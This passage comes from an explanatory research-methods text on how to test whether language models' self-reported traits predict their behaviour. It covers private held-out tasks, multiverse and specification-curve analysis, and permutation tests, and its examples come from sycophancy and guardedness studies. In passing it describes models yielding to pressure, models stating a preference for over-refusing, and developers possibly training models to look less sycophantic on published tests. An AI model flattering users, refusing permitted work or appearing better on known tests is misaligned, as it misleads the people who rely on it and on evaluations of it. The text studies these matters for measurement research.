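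Even a simple trait like verbosity can be ambiguous. In Contreras's study, models' self-reported verbosity correlated at .40 with people's ratings of their verbosity and at .12 with the number of words they wrote, though neither correlation was clearly different from zero. A team that counted words would have tested a different idea from a team that asked people about unnecessary elaboration.

The objection that a new task does not fit the trait's definition is much weaker if the teams address it before the test. Independent raters can compare each new task with the written definition, and the teams can drop the tasks that do not fit. A failure on the remaining tasks then counts against the link. If defenders of the link could instead reject tasks after seeing the results, they could dismiss any failure.

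Published tasks can also enter the training data of later models. A developer might even train its models to resist pressure on those dilemmas, which would make them seem less sycophantic than they are elsewhere. Comparing models released before and after publication would not isolate this effect, because newer models differ in many other ways. The polite-wording factor, for example, correlated at −.68 with release date. A better test is to write two matched versions of each task and publish only one. If a model gives in to pressure much less on the published version, its behavior there is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

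Keeping tasks private makes them hard for others to check. The second team can publish a cryptographic hash of its files in advance, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the files but does not reveal their contents. After the test, the team releases the files, and anyone can confirm that they match the hash. A hash cannot show that nobody tried the tasks beforehand, so an outside group should ideally store them and run the test. Commercial models also limit secrecy, because the company that runs a model receives every prompt. Once researchers have sent a private task to such a model, it is safest to treat the task as used.

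## What is learned by running every defensible analysis?

Preregistration and held-out tasks both lead to a single estimate, so readers still can't tell what an equally reasonable specification would have given. In *Multicurious*, a guide for researchers, Short and colleagues (2026) note that the choices behind a specification are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. A team with no good reason to prefer an empty system prompt to one that describes a helpful assistant can run both. In a multiverse analysis, researchers do this for all their choices at once, running every defensible specification and reporting all the results.

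### From a list of choices to a curve

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They point out that the same raw data can yield many data sets for analysis, because researchers must first decide what to exclude and how to transform and code the rest. Each combination of decisions produces its own data set and possibly its own result.

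One example is a published claim that the effect of fertility on women's religiosity depends on whether they are single. *Increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)* (Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original result was significant at p = .012. To get that result, the researchers had to decide who counts as single and how to estimate when a menstrual cycle began. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the claimed effect was highly sensitive to such decisions, especially the definition of "single".

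Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson added a graph and a test in *Specification curve analysis* (2020). Together, the two methods give this procedure:

1. List the choices and the reasonable options for each.
2. Drop combinations that nobody could defend. For example, a team cannot restrict a trait score to items that a model answered consistently if it asked each item only once.
3. Run all the remaining specifications.
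4. Plot the estimates from lowest to highest, and mark below each one which options produced it.
5. Shuffle the data many times to see what the whole set of results would look like if no link existed.

The plot in step 4 is the specification curve. In the invented study with 72 specifications, the researcher could report just one result, the correlation of .61 between agreeableness and praise for weak essays among the 12 largest models. The curve would show that result at the far right, with the other 71 to its left. If most of the high estimates came from the essay task, the marks below them would line up in that task's row, and readers would see that the link depends on the task.

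### Why the share of significant results is not a test

A large share of the specifications can be significant by chance, because the specifications overlap and their false positives cluster. Suppose 14 of the 72 are significant. If no link existed, an average of 3.6 would be significant by chance, and if the specifications were also independent, 14 or more would be significant in fewer than one in 10,000 studies. But if all 72 always agreed, which is the extreme case of overlap, one study in 20 would find every specification significant even though no link exists.

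A small share of significant specifications is just as hard to interpret. If the true correlation is .20 in every specification and the study has 25 models, on average about 16 percent of the specifications, or 11 or 12 out of 72, will be significant. A reader might call the link fragile when the study merely has too few models.

The share also depends on how many nearly identical configurations the researcher includes. In the peer-review test by Thomas and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a false effect in 3 of the 11 configurations, or 27 percent. These were the three that presented ten reviews at a time. If the test had included only one of those three, the share would have been one in nine, or 11 percent.

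Shuffling solves this problem because it keeps the overlap between specifications. The researcher keeps each model's trait scores together and its behavioral results together, then randomly reassigns the sets of behavioral results among the models. This breaks any link between traits and behavior, but a chance pattern that appears with one prompt can still appear with others. After each shuffle, the researcher reruns all the specifications and records a summary, such as the median correlation or the share that is significant in the predicted direction. After several thousand shuffles, the p value is the proportion of shuffles in which this summary was at least as extreme as in the real data.

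In the earlier example of five models, agreeableness scores had a correlation with sycophancy of zero using the first prompt and .94 using the second. The five sycophancy rates can be assigned to the five models in 120 ways, few enough to check them all. With the second prompt alone, four of the 120 assignments give a correlation of .94 or more, so the p value for a positive link is 4/120, or .033. The average correlation over both prompts is .47, and 19 assignments give an average at least that high, so p = .16 and the link is no longer significant when both prompts are counted.

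The test assumes that any model could just as easily have had any other model's behavior, which is doubtful for models from the same developer. Averaging each developer's models first avoids this problem but leaves fewer observations.

### Collecting new answers under each prompt

Steegen and colleagues reprocessed existing data. A trait study can do the same to test choices such as how to treat missing answers, but testing a different prompt requires collecting new answers. In research on people, the same participants would have to fill in the questionnaire repeatedly and would remember their earlier answers, whereas a language model can start each conversation with no memory of the previous ones.

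The 48 versions of one trait score described earlier require 12 separate rounds of questions, to cover three instructions, two answer orders and two ways of presenting the items. The two rules for missing answers and the two scoring methods require only new calculations, if the researcher saved the answer probabilities. A team that asks nine agreeableness items ten times in each round needs at most 1,080 queries per model, or 43,200 for 40 models. That is about twice the 20,800 queries that the dilemmas in the sample registration would take.

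A model's answers vary by chance from run to run, so two specifications can disagree even if changing the prompt had no effect. The researcher therefore has to run some specifications twice. If the correlation moves by .10 between identical runs, a difference of .10 between prompts is weak evidence that the prompt matters.

One can read the peer-review results of Thomas and colleagues as a multiverse analysis in which each prompt variant produced new answers. The plain prompt, with one review at a time, produced no false effect in any of the 19 models that gave usable answers. A prompt that described the AI-detection method as promising produced a false effect in five of the six OpenAI models and in no others. Presenting ten reviews at a time did so in three Anthropic models and one Google model, none of which had labeled any review as AI-written under the plain prompt.

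The overall rate of false effects, about 12 percent, hides these differences between models. Someone who tested only OpenAI models would conclude that batching is harmless and framing is dangerous, while someone who tested only Anthropic models would conclude the opposite. A careful multiverse would also leave out the prompt that praises the method, because it pushes the model toward one answer.

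Bell and colleagues found a similar dependence when they applied multiverse analysis to machine learning. They tested a disputed claim that an older method of training neural networks, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, works better than the popular Adam, comparing the two at 96 combinations of settings. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, accounted for nearly all the variation in the results. The older method did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam tended to do better outside that range. A second setting, which earlier replications had used to explain the disagreement, had almost no effect.

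They could not run every combination, because a setting such as the learning rate can take any value. They fitted a statistical model to the results so far, used it to predict the results of untried combinations, and then ran those that would most reduce the model's uncertainty. A trait study with thousands of specifications could do the same. Ordinary tuning keeps only the best result, like a researcher who keeps only the prompt that gives a significant link.

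When an LLM judge rates the behavior, researchers have more choices to make. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe software for analyzing long records of AI agents at work. They list the judge model, the rating instructions, the unit of analysis and the statistics as researcher degrees of freedom, and they argue that evaluators must measure the effect of arbitrary choices. For instance, their software helps users test whether the judge's labels change when the categories are renamed but their definitions stay the same. Saving the judge's ratings lets others reanalyze them without querying the judge again. But the researchers caution that judges can agree and still be wrong, and a multiverse in which every specification uses a biased judge will be consistently wrong.

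### A small multiverse for guardedness

Contreras compared 25 models' questionnaire answers with their replies to 20 requests, and measured one trait, guardedness, in enough ways to make a small multiverse. Models that score high on guardedness tend to agree with statements such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse". The table shows how guardedness scores correlated with four measures of guarded behavior.

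| Measure of behavior | Correlation with self-reported guardedness |
|---|---|
| People's ratings, all requests | −.14 |
| LLM judges' ratings, all requests | −.11 |
| People's ratings, four requests that targeted guardedness | .35 |
| Number of refusal phrases, all requests | .39 |

None of the four correlations is significant. Two are slightly negative, two are moderately positive, and their mean and median are both .12. A reader who saw only this summary might conclude that guarded self-descriptions weakly predict guarded behavior and that the study was too small to confirm it.

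However, the number of refusal phrases was a poor measure of guardedness. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't" and for advice to consult a doctor or a lawyer. Models that used more of these phrases seemed less guarded to people, with a correlation of −.42. Contreras had written the requests to bring out degrees of caution rather than outright refusals, and thinks the program mostly counted polite deflections. Contreras therefore does not interpret the correlation of .39.

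Removing one measure, the refusal phrases, lowers the mean from .12 to .03 and the median from .12 to −.11.

The correlations of .39 and −.14 are compatible. Models that described themselves as guarded used more refusal phrases (.39), and people saw models that used more of these phrases as less guarded (−.42). If self-reports were related to people's ratings only through refusal phrases, the expected correlation between them would be .39 × −.42, or about −.16, which is close to the −.14 Contreras found. Averaging .39 with −.14 wrongly treats them as estimates of the same relationship.

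The result for the four targeted requests is more interesting because they were meant to bring out the behavior in question, but it also depends on the analysis. When Contreras averaged people's ratings for each model, the correlation was .35 (p = .08). When Contreras calculated a separate correlation for each request, all four were positive and averaged .25 (p = .04). An analysis of the individual ratings gave a positive but nonsignificant result. Each model had only six to nine ratings on these requests, on average, and the .35 would not be significant after correcting for the five traits tested. Contreras treats the result as a hypothesis for later research, which seems right. A new study could test it with many more requests that call for caution.

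### Specifications that measure different things

In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021), Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that researchers should pool specifications only if there is no good reason to prefer one over another. If some are clearly worse, including them mixes good estimates with bad ones without making the analysis more thorough. The larger number of results can also make the conclusion look better supported than it is.

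Specifications may not be equivalent, for several reasons. One may measure the behavior badly, as the refusal phrases did. One may be much less precise than another, for example because it covers 12 models instead of 40. They may also answer different questions. For instance, a correlation that controls for model size shows whether agreeableness predicts sycophancy among models of similar size, while one without the control also reflects differences between large and small models.

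Pooling can hide a real link as easily as it can create a false one. Suppose a good measure of sycophancy correlates with agreeableness at .45, and a skeptic adds three measures that are unrelated to sycophancy and have zero correlation with agreeableness. The average correlation drops to .11, and three-quarters of the specifications show no link.

Del Giudice and Gangestad would have researchers separate the choices in which the options are equivalent from those in which one option is better, and from those in which nobody yet knows. Contreras's study has examples of all three:

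- **Equivalent:** For the seven models that reveal answer probabilities, trait scores based on probabilities correlated at an average of .999 with scores based on 30 repeated answers. Either method will do, and running both would double the number of specifications while adding almost nothing.
- **Not equivalent:** An earlier version of the analysis failed to reverse the scores of items that pointed the opposite way. This error had produced a positive correlation for guardedness, which disappeared when Contreras corrected it. The faulty scores do not belong in any multiverse.
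- **Uncertain:** All 20 requests give a more reliable measure of behavior than the four targeted ones, but the four may be more relevant. A researcher can report separate results for the two sets and leave them unpooled.

Deciding what is equivalent is another choice for the researcher, and someone who dislikes a result can find a reason to call its measure inferior. The reason for considering the refusal phrases inferior did not depend on the self-reports, because Contreras compared the phrases with people's ratings. Before calculating any link between trait scores and behavior, a researcher could make this kind of comparison a rule, such as dropping every automatic text measure that correlates below .30 with people's ratings of the same trait.

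Such a rule would have kept only two of the six automatic measures Contreras tried, the number of words (.44) and the number of disclaimers (.41). It would have removed the misleading result for guardedness, but also a favorable result for the number of offers to continue the conversation. That measure correlated at only .18 with people's ratings of verbosity, but it was the only one of the six whose correlation with the matching self-report had a confidence interval entirely above zero (r = .35, interval .01 to .64).

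### Who chooses the checks?

Thomas and colleagues doubt that a multiverse protects against p-hacking. The researcher decides which specifications to run and report, so selective reporting of results can become selective reporting of specifications. They add that a result's stability across a hand-picked set of specifications puts no limit on the error across all the specifications the researcher could have run.

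In the invented study, for example, 18 of the 72 specifications use the essay task. If a chance pattern connects agreeableness with praise for essays, most of the 18 may show it. A researcher could publish those 18 as a complete multiverse and say that the link holds across three prompts, two scoring rules and three groups of models. Shuffling would not expose the problem, because the test assumes that the researcher chose the essay task in advance. If the four tasks are unrelated, reporting the best of four separate multiverses again gives an 18.5 percent chance of a false positive.

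This is a good objection to treating a multiverse as proof, but researchers can abuse a single specification in the same way, and it gives readers less information. A reader who sees 18 specifications but only one task can at least ask about other tasks.

Researchers can answer much of the objection by preregistering the multiverse. In the framework by Bell and colleagues, a multiverse needs only a search space (the set of reasonable choices) and an evaluation function (the quantity to calculate for each one). A team can write down both before it collects data. For a trait study, the team would list the prompts, scoring rules, criterion tasks and groups of models, along with the rules for dropping specifications. It would also specify the one summary it will test and how it will shuffle the data. A team that registers the median correlation cannot switch to the share of significant results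 if the median is lower than it hoped.

Registering the list does not stop a private search, since the team could first run 72 specifications on existing models and then register the most favorable 18. To guard against this, the team would have to run the registered set on models released later, as Thomas and colleagues propose for a single configuration. Running 48 versions of a questionnaire on each new model takes more queries than running one, but the wait for new models is the same.

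Another answer is to let other people suggest the specifications. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025), a tutorial in the journal *Psychological Methods*, acknowledges that researchers can still add or omit analyses selectively and proposes crowdsourcing the choices. Its example is a large project on how words prime related words in many languages. For a trait study, the team could invite researchers who expect a link and others who doubt it. A skeptic would be unlikely to leave out the three other tasks. But a crowd can suggest bad measures, so the team would need to screen the suggestions for equivalence before anyone sees how they affect the link.
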